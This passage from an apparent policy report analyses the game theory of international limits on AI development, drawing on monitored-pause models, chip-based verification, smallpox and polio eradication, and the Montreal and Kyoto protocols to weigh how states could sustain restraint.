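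A greater danger from AI does not always make the agreement easier to sustain. The game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe, while Gan's simulation gives 80% for a race from the start of the pause. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather wait than race in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts only 0.1 months.

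As in the extension of RAND's model, a race can be too dangerous to be a credible punishment. In the high-risk case, the United States and China would have no credible threat during the first six months unless they had another penalty available.

Another doubtful assumption is that a follower wins a strategic advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start passes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for an attack or coercion. AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is much harder than matching a paused leader. If that is the relevant goal, the response window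 could be far longer than Gan's 12 months.

His game also covers a single round of decisions, without the repeated play in RAND's model, and assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms.

### Inspections that reveal too much

The only drawback of monitoring that Gan counts is the resources it uses. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the greater obstacle may be what inspections reveal. To be sure that a rival is complying, a state may need so much access that it also learns things that threaten the rival's security. For example, inspectors checking that a data centre was not training a prohibited model might discover how the military used its AI systems or where they were vulnerable. Limiting their access to prevent this might cause them to miss a violation.

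Adding the loss of secrets to Gan's example makes agreement harder. At the start, each country is 0.64 better off with a monitored pause than with a race. Either country would refuse to join if it valued the secrets exposed by inspection at more than that. By month 12 the margin is only 0.30. Making inspections more intrusive to keep up with the shrinking window could therefore end the agreement sooner than the financial cost alone would.

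Audits could also reveal the leading country's methods to the follower, which could then catch up faster after a breakout. Gan estimates that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster diffusion would shorten it. Plan A's research transparency would make cheating easier to recognise but could leave less time to respond.

The seriousness of this problem depends on what the agreement covers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A limit on large training runs would not necessarily require access to those devices. Harack also thinks research and policy changes made now could reduce the costs and security concerns of later verification.

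### Verification without control over the chips

Building checks into AI chips is one way to verify an agreement without giving inspectors full access. In *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each chip that could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done and would do. Rival states might each supply one of two such processors, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

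Even this would give only a chance of detecting tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100, the chance would fall to about 10%, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements based on verification from agreements based on rulesets, under which the chips carry the agreed rules, and analyse the stability of each separately. The difference matters if a state decides to break the agreement suddenly and openly. Verification can show immediately that the state has started a prohibited training run, but the state still has its chips and can continue. Deterrence then depends entirely on how quickly and effectively others respond. In Gan's example, a breakout in month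 24 would succeed in 5.74 months, so even instant detection would come too late if the leader needed six months to restart.

The leader could respond faster by keeping staff and data centres ready to resume development at any time. But the same preparations would also let it break out faster, which could make its rival less willing to rely on the agreement.

Rules enforced by the chips could slow a sudden defection, since a state would first have to defeat the hardware or obtain other chips. But they would also require more trust in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the other's chips, it might exploit hidden flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict them. A government might therefore accept hardware that reported a violation but refuse hardware that could prevent one.

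## Smallpox eradication and goods that depend on the least effort

The models so far describe limits that no state has yet accepted. Disease eradication shows how states behaved when they tried to supply a weakest-link good. In 1967 smallpox had disappeared from rich countries but still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing ones. Ten years later it was no longer spreading anywhere, although the World Health Organization (WHO), which ran the campaign, could not punish a country that failed to do its part.

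### How one country could undo the campaign

A country eliminates a disease when it stops the spread within its borders, and the world eradicates it when every country has done so. According to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, a country must immunise at least 1 − 1/*R*₀ of its people to succeed, where *R*₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect in a population without immunity. For polio *R*₀ is about 6, so the threshold is about 83%. Eradication requires even the country with the lowest coverage to reach that threshold.

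A high average immunisation rate is not enough to eradicate smallpox. If nine countries of equal size immunise 95% of their people and the tenth country immunises 60%, the average is 91.5%, but the disease survives in the tenth country and can spread from there. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease later returned from South Africa.

Eradication is an assurance game if the last country would gain from joining in, and a prisoner's dilemma if it would not. Barrett gives two reasons why that country might refuse. It counts only its own benefit, although eliminating smallpox there would let every other country stop vaccinating. Vaccination in the other countries also reduces the number of infections that reach it, which gives it less reason to act.

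Suppose eradication would save each of ten countries 3, and elimination costs nine of them 2 each and the tenth 4. The tenth refuses, although eradication would save 30 in total and cost only 22. Someone could force it to take part, or the other nine could pay it slightly more than 1 out of their combined gain of 9.

### Costs, benefits and donors

Eradicating smallpox did not require force. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) estimates that eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, mostly because the country could stop vaccinating. India gained about as much, mainly from avoided infections, and eliminating the disease cost it only about $17 million more than it would otherwise have spent. India had already tried to eliminate smallpox and failed because, like many poor countries, it lacked the technical and managerial expertise, so it needed help rather than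 a penalty.

International donors spent about $100 million over ten years, and the world saved about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were about 450 times the cost. In an earlier paper, Barrett put the ratio at about 90 to 1. Donors paid about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries, and those countries paid the rest. The United States could have paid the donors' whole share and still gained 50 times what it spent. Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if it has a member that would gain from providing the good alone.

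Even so, the campaign received little money. WHO's members approved its first budget by only two votes, and in the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, wrote that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that theory gave no reason to expect countries to free-ride, either in eliminating the disease or in paying for others to do so.

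Barrett offers two explanations for the shortage. The United States may have hoped that other countries would contribute, and thought that they should, since they would benefit too. The gains were also spread so thinly within each country that no group lobbied hard for the programme. The first explanation reflects a general difficulty with helping the weakest member. Eradication depended on the least successful country, but a dollar of aid was equally useful whichever donor gave it. Paying for the campaign was therefore an aggregate-effort problem, in which each donor could wait for the others to contribute.

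### Finding the last cases

Smallpox was unusually easy to monitor. It produced a visible rash and had no animal host, so health workers could search for patients from house to house. By isolating each patient and vaccinating the people nearby, they stopped outbreaks without having to vaccinate everyone. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977, and searches continued for about two more years before an international commission certified the disease's eradication.

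The search was hardest to sustain near the end, when the places that still had smallpox often had more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where famine was a much bigger concern than a mild form of smallpox. A similar problem could arise if the last AI developers outside a limit were in countries whose governments cared little about it.

### Why polio has lasted

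The polio campaign was supposed to take 12 years. By 2017 it was nearing the end of its third decade, and missed deadlines had raised its costs, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*. In 2004 Barrett thought the hardest place to eliminate polio might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Wild poliovirus is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Pakistan's polio cases fell from 74 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 and 7 by 25 October 2026, according to WHO figures in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Afghanistan's fell from 25 to 21 and then doubled to 42. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reported that Afghan health authorities blamed the rise on refugees returning from Pakistan. But the Taliban had also suspended house-to-house vaccination in autumn 2024. Kamal Shah, a former UNICEF communications officer quoted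 in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026), said families could not take their children to the mosques where vaccination continued.

The Taliban government supports the goal of eradication. In November 2026 it began a campaign to reach 12.8 million children, at the same time as one in Pakistan. It disagrees with WHO about the method, which matters because children the teams miss can keep the virus circulating. A government could likewise endorse a limit on AI but refuse the inspections needed to make it work.

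WHO has publicly pressured governments that fall behind. In 2004 its polio team named the countries and provinces responsible and said they were putting a $3 billion investment at risk. Publicity is a weak sanction, and the restriction in Afghanistan has lasted about two years. Stronger pressure would not solve every problem. The Pakistani government already wants the campaign to succeed, but vaccination teams there face misinformation, refusals and militant attacks, according to Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026).

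### The minimum-effort game

Wanting the same outcome may not be enough even without war, poverty or disagreement about methods. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with a minimum-effort game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In dollars, the payoff was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

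The table shows three of the seven choices.

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Nobody gains by free-riding here. If everyone else chooses 7, a player who drops to 6 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the minimum falls. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The best equilibrium pays each player almost twice as much as the worst.

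The students who played it often ended up at the worst one. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, summarises what happened:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 72% chose the lowest effort by round 10 |
| The same groups when effort cost nothing | 96% chose the highest effort by round 5 |
| The same groups after the cost returned | 84% chose the lowest effort by round 5 |
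| Fixed pairs | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | No clear trend |

The students understood the game, since nearly all of them chose the highest effort when it was free. Their difficulty was uncertainty about what the others would choose. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the player needs to be just over 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of the other 14, if their choices are independent.

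The result for fixed pairs is encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, which would deal with each other repeatedly. But the pairs had several rounds to build trust, and a mistake cost them only cents. If a single breakout could give one state a decisive lead, neither could safely learn by trial and error.

Unlike the students, governments can also talk and set up institutions. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025), players could form institutions that acted only by unanimous decision. These institutions had little power, but players formed them and contributed more as a result. Players still fell short of the best outcome, which several standard theories predicted they would reach.

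### Treaties between unequal states

The minimum-effort game gives every player the same payoffs, but states usually differ in how much of a public good they want. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) examines treaties between states that differ in this way. In the model, each country has a preferred level of effort, which it would choose if all the others matched it. Without a treaty, no country will exceed its preferred level, so the country with the lowest one sets the level for everyone.

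If all countries are identical, they agree on the best level of provision and don't need a treaty. If they differ, a treaty that raises the level has to include the least keen country, which would be better off outside, so no such treaty is stable without payments between members. With payments, at least one such treaty is stable and leaves every country better off than with no treaty.

For example, suppose a common level of effort *Q* is worth *Q* to State A and 3*Q* to State B, and costs each of them *Q*²/2. A prefers a level of 1 and B prefers a level of 3.

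| | Level | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Treaty without payment | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Treaty with B paying A 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The treaty sets the limit at the level that gives the two states the largest combined payoff. A would refuse that level without compensation, but any payment from B between 0.5 and 1.5 makes both states better off. The difference between the states helps them agree, because B gains enough from a stricter limit to compensate A for its effort.

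If B paid a government that saw little danger in AI to accept a limit, that government would have a reason to exaggerate its reluctance so that B would pay more.

The model has two gaps that matter more for AI. First, it assumes that countries settle on the best equilibrium available to them, which the large groups in the experiments failed to do. Second, it assumes that countries carry out a treaty once they join, so it explains participation but not compliance. A state that took B's payment and then raced in secret could save the cost of restraint and also gain a military lead, and the model doesn't account for that lead.

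### Weaker-link goods

Few real problems follow the weakest-link rule exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe a milder version, the weaker-link good, where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. Their examples include protection against computer viruses, where one careless user endangers a network but each careful user still makes it somewhat safer.

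This small change can bring free-riding back. In one of their examples, two players each decide whether to contribute one unit at a cost of 2. One unit gives each player a benefit of 3, and two units give each a benefit of 4.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by contributing if B does not, and by not contributing if B does. This is a game of chicken, in which each player hopes the other will do the work. Under a strict weakest-link rule, a lone contribution would benefit neither player, so neither could profit from the other's effort without contributing too.

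Arce and Sandler also class treaty enforcement as a weaker-link good, and give the example of stopping smuggled chemicals. They place verification nearer the opposite end, where the largest effort counts most. Verification and enforcement of an AI limit might differ in the same way. One state with good satellites and intelligence could detect large data centres for all the others, but chips would leak through whichever country policed export controls least.

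### Whether AI restraint fits

A calculation with five developers shows why AI safety can look like either kind of good. The example is illustrative and doesn't come from any of these works. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer's risk is 20% instead, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99⁴, or 23.2%.

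| Risks | All five continue | One stops (the riskiest, if they differ) | The other four stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1% |
| 20% for one, 1% for the other four | 23.2% | 3.9% | 20% |

Both rows use the same formula, and every developer adds to the total risk in each. When the developers are equally careful, safety depends on their combined effort, and an agreement among four of them removes most of the danger. When one developer is far more dangerous than the rest, safety behaves like a weakest-link good, and the other four could stop work entirely and reduce the risk by only about three percentage points.

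A dangerous developer would not necessarily have to stop. If it adopted the others' methods and cut its risk to 1%, the total risk would fall from 23.2% to 4.9%. If the four careful developers halved their own risks instead, the total would fall only to 21.6%. Sharing safety methods with the worst performer could therefore reduce the total risk far more than improving the best performers, provided the methods did not also help the worst performer race.

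Equally careful developers can also form a weakest link if their risks are not independent. If a single cause with a 1% probability would make all five fail, the total risk stays at 1% until the last developer stops, as in RAND's model.

Even if AI safety is a weakest-link good, its payoffs differ from those of smallpox eradication in two ways that make enforcement more necessary. First, no country gained an advantage over its rivals by keeping smallpox, whereas a state that races alone may gain a great deal. Second, countries could stop vaccinating once the virus was gone, but the knowledge and chips used to build AI would remain after a limit was agreed. States would have to keep restraining themselves and inspecting one another for as long as the danger lasted.

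In this respect an AI limit is closer to the continuing control of a disease than to its eradication. Barrett finds that control encourages free-riding, because each country's vaccination reduces the others' incentive to vaccinate, and that a global programme of control would need enforcement. Smallpox eradication shows that states can supply a weakest-link good without punishment when all of them want it and the work comes to an end, but it is weak evidence that they could do so for AI.

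### Which states would have to take part

The smallpox campaign worked mainly because the countries that still had the disease were willing but unable to eliminate it. Some failures to comply with an AI limit would also come from inability. A government might not know what its data centres were running, or a company might be unable to protect a model from theft. Trained inspectors, monitoring equipment and better security would help in such cases, whereas sanctions would only take resources from a party already trying to comply.

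A state that could comply but preferred to race would need a payment or a penalty. It would also have reason to claim it was unable to comply, for example by blaming a prohibited training run on a company it said it could not control. Other states could test that claim by offering help. A state that still fails after accepting inspectors probably lacks the means, but others would have reason to suspect the intentions of one that asks for equipment and keeps inspectors out.

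An AI limit has one clear advantage over eradication because far fewer countries can break it. Smallpox could circulate in poor countries with hardly any scientific infrastructure, so the campaign had to reach countries with little power. Frontier AI requires chips, electricity and skilled staff on a scale that few countries have. A country with none of these adds nothing to the total in the five-developer calculation, and its signature would not affect safety unless it could host someone else's data centre or resell chips.

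Participation by every capable developer could therefore be enough, and for now there are few of them. Their number will grow if cheaper chips and better algorithms let more countries build dangerous systems. In the minimum-effort game, the confidence each player needs in every other player rises from 50% with two players to 84% with five.

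## The Montreal Protocol and goods that depend on combined effort

Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it. But when a harm adds up across countries, as ozone depletion and greenhouse warming do, no single country is indispensable, so each can hope that the others will do enough. This makes it hard to persuade countries to join a treaty at all. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, overcame this problem, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases did not.

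### How many countries a treaty can hold

Suppose *N* identical countries each decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. If *b* is below 1 and *bN* is above 1, this is an *N*-player prisoner's dilemma, because no country gains from its own contribution but all are better off if all contribute than if none do.

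*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) adds a treaty to a slightly more general version of this game. Countries first choose whether to join. The members then decide together whether to contribute, and each outsider decides for itself. Outsiders never contribute, since *b* is below 1. If *k* members all contribute, each gets *kb* − 1, so they contribute only when *k* is greater than 1/*b*. The treaty ends up with the smallest whole number of members above 1/*b*.

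If there are 100 countries and *b* is 0.3, then 1/*b* is 3.33 and the treaty has four members. Each member gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, while each outsider gets 1.2. No member leaves, because the other three would get −0.1 each if they continued, so they would stop and the country that left would get 0. No fifth country joins either, since its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. Joining is therefore a game of chicken, because each country does best by staying out while four others join, but would rather be the fourth member than let the treaty collapse.

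| *b* | Members out of 100 | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 116 | 2,900 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 68 | 200 |
| 0.0101 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

When cooperation would achieve a great deal, few countries join the treaty, and it secures 4% of the possible gain. Every country joins only when there is almost nothing to gain. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had reached similarly bleak results with two related models.

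Countries might try to solve this problem with a minimum participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough of them have ratified it. If the minimum were all 100, one refusal would block the treaty as written. But with *b* at 0.3, the other 99 would each get 28.7 by going ahead without the country that refused, and nothing by giving up. They would renegotiate, and a country that expected this would stay out. The clause works at four members because the other three would give up if one refused.

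Another way to get every country to join a treaty is to require little of them. Barrett describes consensus treaties, in which all the countries concerned take part but each contributes too little, because the members could not credibly punish a country for leaving a more demanding treaty. The choice is then between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one.

The model assumes that members obey the treaty. Barrett finds the same limit on full cooperation in a repeated game where members can cheat, because a country that cheats does no more damage than one that leaves, and whatever deters countries from leaving also deters them from cheating. This result depends on countries being able to see what the others do. Under an AI limit, a state that raced in secret could gain more than one that left openly, since the others would keep to the limit.

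Laboratory evidence supports some of this pessimism. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm) found that players who could choose whether to join a coalition did about as badly as theory predicted. When all players had to negotiate a common minimum contribution, they often came close to the best possible result, but nobody can oblige governments to take part. The theory may also be less general than it looks. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that economists had derived the small-coalition result from particular formulas for costs and benefits.

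### Why the rich countries acted on ozone

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its obligations are deep. The original text (FCDO, 1990) required producers to halve their output of the main chemicals from 1986 levels, with an allowance for supplying developing countries. Later amendments phased out the most harmful substances.

Part of the explanation is that the rich countries were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that ozone depletion threatened many deaths from skin cancer, while replacing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, cost relatively little. He thinks every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. In the notation above, *b* was greater than 1 for them. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes,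 and the treaty created a market for these as it phased out CFCs. This mattered because the American industries affected were worth more than $350 billion in today's money, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*.

Poorer countries still had less reason to act, and production could still move to any country outside the treaty, an effect known as trade leakage. The protocol gave developing countries more time to reach the same end point as other countries. In 1990, its members also agreed to pay developing countries' costs through a Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The current treaty text, UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has an article on a financial mechanism in place of the one on technical assistance in UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*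 (1987).

Barrett cautions that payments did not remove the need for enforcement, because rich countries then had to keep paying. The payments did make it fairer to threaten a poor country that refused to join. The threat was a ban on members trading the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members.

### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

Adding trade to the model shows what such a ban can do. Keep the 100 countries and the *b* of 0.3, and suppose that each country gains 0.025 from trading with each of the others. If a treaty stops all trade between members and outsiders, the payoffs for one country are:

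| Other countries in the treaty | It joins | It stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | 2.48 |
| 40 | 12.30 | 13.48 |
| 64 | 20.10 | 20.08 |
| 99 | 31.48 | 29.70 |

A country does better inside the treaty only once 64 of the other 99 have joined, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The treaty now has two equilibria, one with no members and one with all 100 countries. Contributing to the public good is still costly, but joining the treaty has become an assurance game.

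Here the minimum participation clause serves a different purpose, which is to remove the risk of joining early. If the treaty takes effect only after 65 countries ratify it, a country that ratifies early risks nothing, because it has no obligations until the total reaches 65, and at that point every remaining country will want to join. Montreal's clause set the threshold by consumption, so the protocol could enter into force only when states accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. They had done so by the start of 1989.

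The members also had to be willing to impose the ban, and they were, because it would have stopped production from moving to outsiders and undoing their own cuts. This leakage usually weakens a treaty, but here it made the threat of a ban credible. Barrett reports that the threat alone was enough. The protocol also provided for a possible ban on goods made using the chemicals but not containing them. Experts judged this impractical, and the members never adopted it. They did extend the main ban to other substances, and an amendment in the University of Oregon treaty database bars exports of a newly controlled chemical to any state outside the protocol.

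The treaty's contribution to this success is disputed. If the leading states would have cut CFCs anyway, the protocol may only have formalized their plans. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect. There is also evidence for tipping. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a study by Ulrich Wagner which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify, because of the trade restriction.

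### Kyoto without a penalty for staying out

Kyoto borrowed much of Montreal's design, including targets, timetables and a minimum participation clause. Barrett attributes Kyoto's failure partly to climate change being a harder problem than ozone depletion and partly to what the negotiators left out.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | All members, with more time for developing countries | Industrialised countries |
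| How long the limits last | Permanently | 2008 to 2012 |
| What they cover | Production and consumption | Emissions |
| Help for developing countries | A fund that pays their costs | Credits for individual projects |
| Penalty for staying out | No trade with members in the controlled chemicals | None |

Barrett (1998) calculated in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that the world should gain from Kyoto's cuts if countries made them cheaply. This collective gain was not enough to make each country join. President Reagan had ratified Montreal after a unanimous Senate vote. Sunstein (2019) recalls in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto because of the harm he expected to the American economy, and pointed to a 95–0 Senate vote.

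The United States lost no trade by staying out of Kyoto, so the treaty's participation clause had no tipping point to reach. Most of the countries that joined gave up little. China and India had no limits to meet. Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990, and its emissions in 2005 were 29% below that level. When the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and demanded more generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Granting that credit kept them in the treaty but made it shallower.

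Adding a trade ban afterwards would have been difficult. Making almost any product causes some emissions, so the ban would have had to target goods by how factories made them, which Montreal's experts had found impracticable. A general trade ban would have hurt the countries imposing it and might have started a trade war.

### An experiment on linking trade to a public good

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this danger with 600 students at two German universities. Players in groups of five chose whether to hand in a red card, which contributed to a public good, or a black one, which did not. In the unlinked game, each player received the full gains from trade whatever he or she did, and always earned 3 tokens more by not contributing. In the linked game, contributors traded only with contributors and the rest only with one another. The linked payoffs, in tokens, were:

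| Gains from trade | Player's choice | No others contribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Contribute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low | Do not | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| High | Contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| High | Do not | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

With high gains from trade, a player does better by contributing once three others do. With low gains, all four others must contribute.

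Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on whether to link, playing five more rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote for linking imposed it on everyone, but players could still choose either card. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes when gains were high and four when they were low, and those who voted for it had to contribute. Each combination had 20 groups.

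| Rule | Gains from trade | Groups that tried linking | Groups that then coordinated well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | High | 19 | 15 |
| Multilateral | High | 19 | Almost all |
| Unilateral | Low | 20 | Fewer than half |
| Multilateral | Low | 15 | 15 |

In the unilateral version with low gains, linking at first raised contributions and lowered earnings. Before the first vote, players contributed 46% of the time and earned an average of 11.3 tokens a round. In the five rounds after it, when every group was linked, they contributed 58% of the time but earned 10.8 tokens, because contributors and non-contributors had stopped trading with each other. Contributions in unlinked groups tended to fall over time, so earnings might have dropped without the link too. Still, groups seldom recovered from a failure. In 15 of 18 cases, they failed again or abandoned linking.

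Groups took longer to establish a link under the multilateral rule, but they avoided most of these losses. The commitment to contribute seems to have mattered more than the vote. In another version, a majority could impose the link without committing to contribute, and groups did no better than under the unilateral rule.

Linking is risky, even when everyone would gain from its success, because outsiders may retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders, and he assumed that outsiders would agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that if outsiders do retaliate, the tipping point always lies above half of the other countries, so a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out. The experiment was designed so that trade survived whenever players chose not to link,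 but a failed attempt to link real trade agreements could damage trade that was working before.

### Which AI harms add up

Some AI dangers add up like emissions. Each developer can add an independent risk of losing control (as in the earlier five-developer calculation), more dangerous models that a thief could steal, and more cyberattacks assisted by poorly guarded models. Other dangers do not add up. If a model that anyone can download gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen, four more such models may add little harm.

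Where harms do add up, outsiders gain from the members' restraint. They may also pick up the customers, investors and researchers that restrained developers lose. With five developers and a *b* of 0.6, two can sustain an agreement, since two is more than 1/*b* (1.67), and each of them gets 0.2. The other three get 1.2 each by staying out, although all five would get 2 each if everyone took part. On these payoffs, an agreement between the United States and China alone could hold, but the others would have no reason to join.

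Members cannot deny outsiders the added safety, but they can deny them other things, most clearly advanced chips, because so few companies can make them. Members could also refuse outsiders access to models that run on members' own servers, and keep outsiders' AI services out of their markets. They could not take back a model that had already been published or stolen. Montreal's experience suggests limiting any ban to things that officials can identify. Customs officers could identify a chip or an online AI service, as they could a refrigerator containing CFCs. They would have no good way of recognising software written with the help of an unrestrained model, which is more like a product made using CFCs.

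Leakage might make some of these threats credible. A government that had slowed its own developers would have a commercial reason to keep unrestrained foreign rivals out of its market. A threat to stop selling chips may be less credible, because it costs the seller revenue and encourages the buyer to develop its own.

The tipping point would depend on whom each country trades with. In the trade example above, a country gains by joining if more than about 64% of its trade is with members. A country that bought its chips and AI services mainly from American companies might accept a limit once the United States did, while one that depended on Chinese suppliers might stay out until China joined. The result could be two blocs instead of universal membership.

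A participation clause could prevent this by delaying the limit until both powers had ratified it. Montreal's two-thirds rule, if applied to shares of computing power, would not ensure this, because the United States could have met it alone by Epoch AI's figures for May 2025. The minimum would have had to exceed 85% to require China's ratification as well.

### Where the comparison with ozone fails

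Countries that gave up CFCs could keep using refrigerators because substitutes were available. If a treaty prohibited the most capable AI systems, nothing comparable could replace them, although less capable systems might do much of the same commercial work. Leading companies would therefore have more reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence than a safety standard they could meet. The standard would let them sell approved systems in a market closed to their less careful rivals, much as the CFC manufacturers profited from selling the substitutes, while a ban would give them no such market.

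The leading states also wanted to protect the ozone layer whatever others did. An AI limit could begin in the same way only if the United States or China thought the danger was great enough to justify stopping first. Neither government has shown that it thinks so.

The largest difference is military advantage, which was not at stake with CFCs or smallpox. In the trade example, a country that leaves the full treaty saves 0.7 on its contribution and loses about 2.5 in trade. If racing outside the treaty also brought a strategic gain of 3, it would gain by leaving, and the trade ban would no longer keep countries in the treaty. Trade restrictions might persuade countries that want AI mainly for their economies to join a limit, but a state that expected a decisive lead from racing would probably accept the loss of trade.

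## Experiments on avoiding a catastrophic threshold

The members of the Montreal Protocol threatened a trade ban to give other countries a reason to join. If catastrophe would strike at a known threshold, the danger could provide that reason, because a country that did too little to prevent the catastrophe would suffer from it along with everyone else. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) showed that a climate treaty could work this way, but that uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually restores the prisoner's dilemma.

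### How a known line changes the game

Suppose five countries face a shared danger, and each unit of restraint lowers the payoff of the country that supplies it by 1. Each country loses a further 6 unless the five together supply at least 10 units. If every country supplies 2 units, a country that stopped would save 2 but lose 6, so restraint is an equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a country acting alone would have to give up 10 to avoid losing 6. This is an assurance game, and a treaty needs to do little more than assign each country its share.

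Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 5 and 15 units, with every point equally likely. The average is still 10, but the countries need 15 units to be completely safe. Within this range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 to the country supplying it and 3 to all five combined. Since the unit costs 1, the group gains from it but the country supplying it loses.

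In the table, T is the payoff of a country that supplies nothing while the other four supply their shares, and S is the payoff of a country that supplies its share alone.

| Position of the line | Share that removes the danger | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 10 | 2 | −6 | −2 | −6 | −8 | Assurance |
| Between 8 and 12 | 2.4 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −6 | −8.4 | Assurance |
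| Between 5 and 15 | 3 | −1.8 | −3 | −6 | −9 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The game changes when the range becomes wider than the loss divided by the cost of a unit, which is 6 units here.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect. If the loss were equally likely to be 4 or 8, the average would still be 6, and countries that went by the average would make the same choices.

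Barrett's model adds a steady benefit from restraint and a cost that rises with each unit. In his example, 20 countries face a threshold known to be at 600 units. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, but the countries can coordinate on avoiding it only if the loss would be at least 420.5 each. If the threshold lies somewhere between 590 and 610, Barrett's table raises the minimum loss needed for coordination to 8,703. This seems too high, because directly checking whether one country would gain by reducing its share gives a minimum loss of 590. For a threshold between 450 and 750, the same check gives 10,950. Wide uncertainty therefore makes coordination much harder, but narrow uncertainty does much less harm than the table implies.

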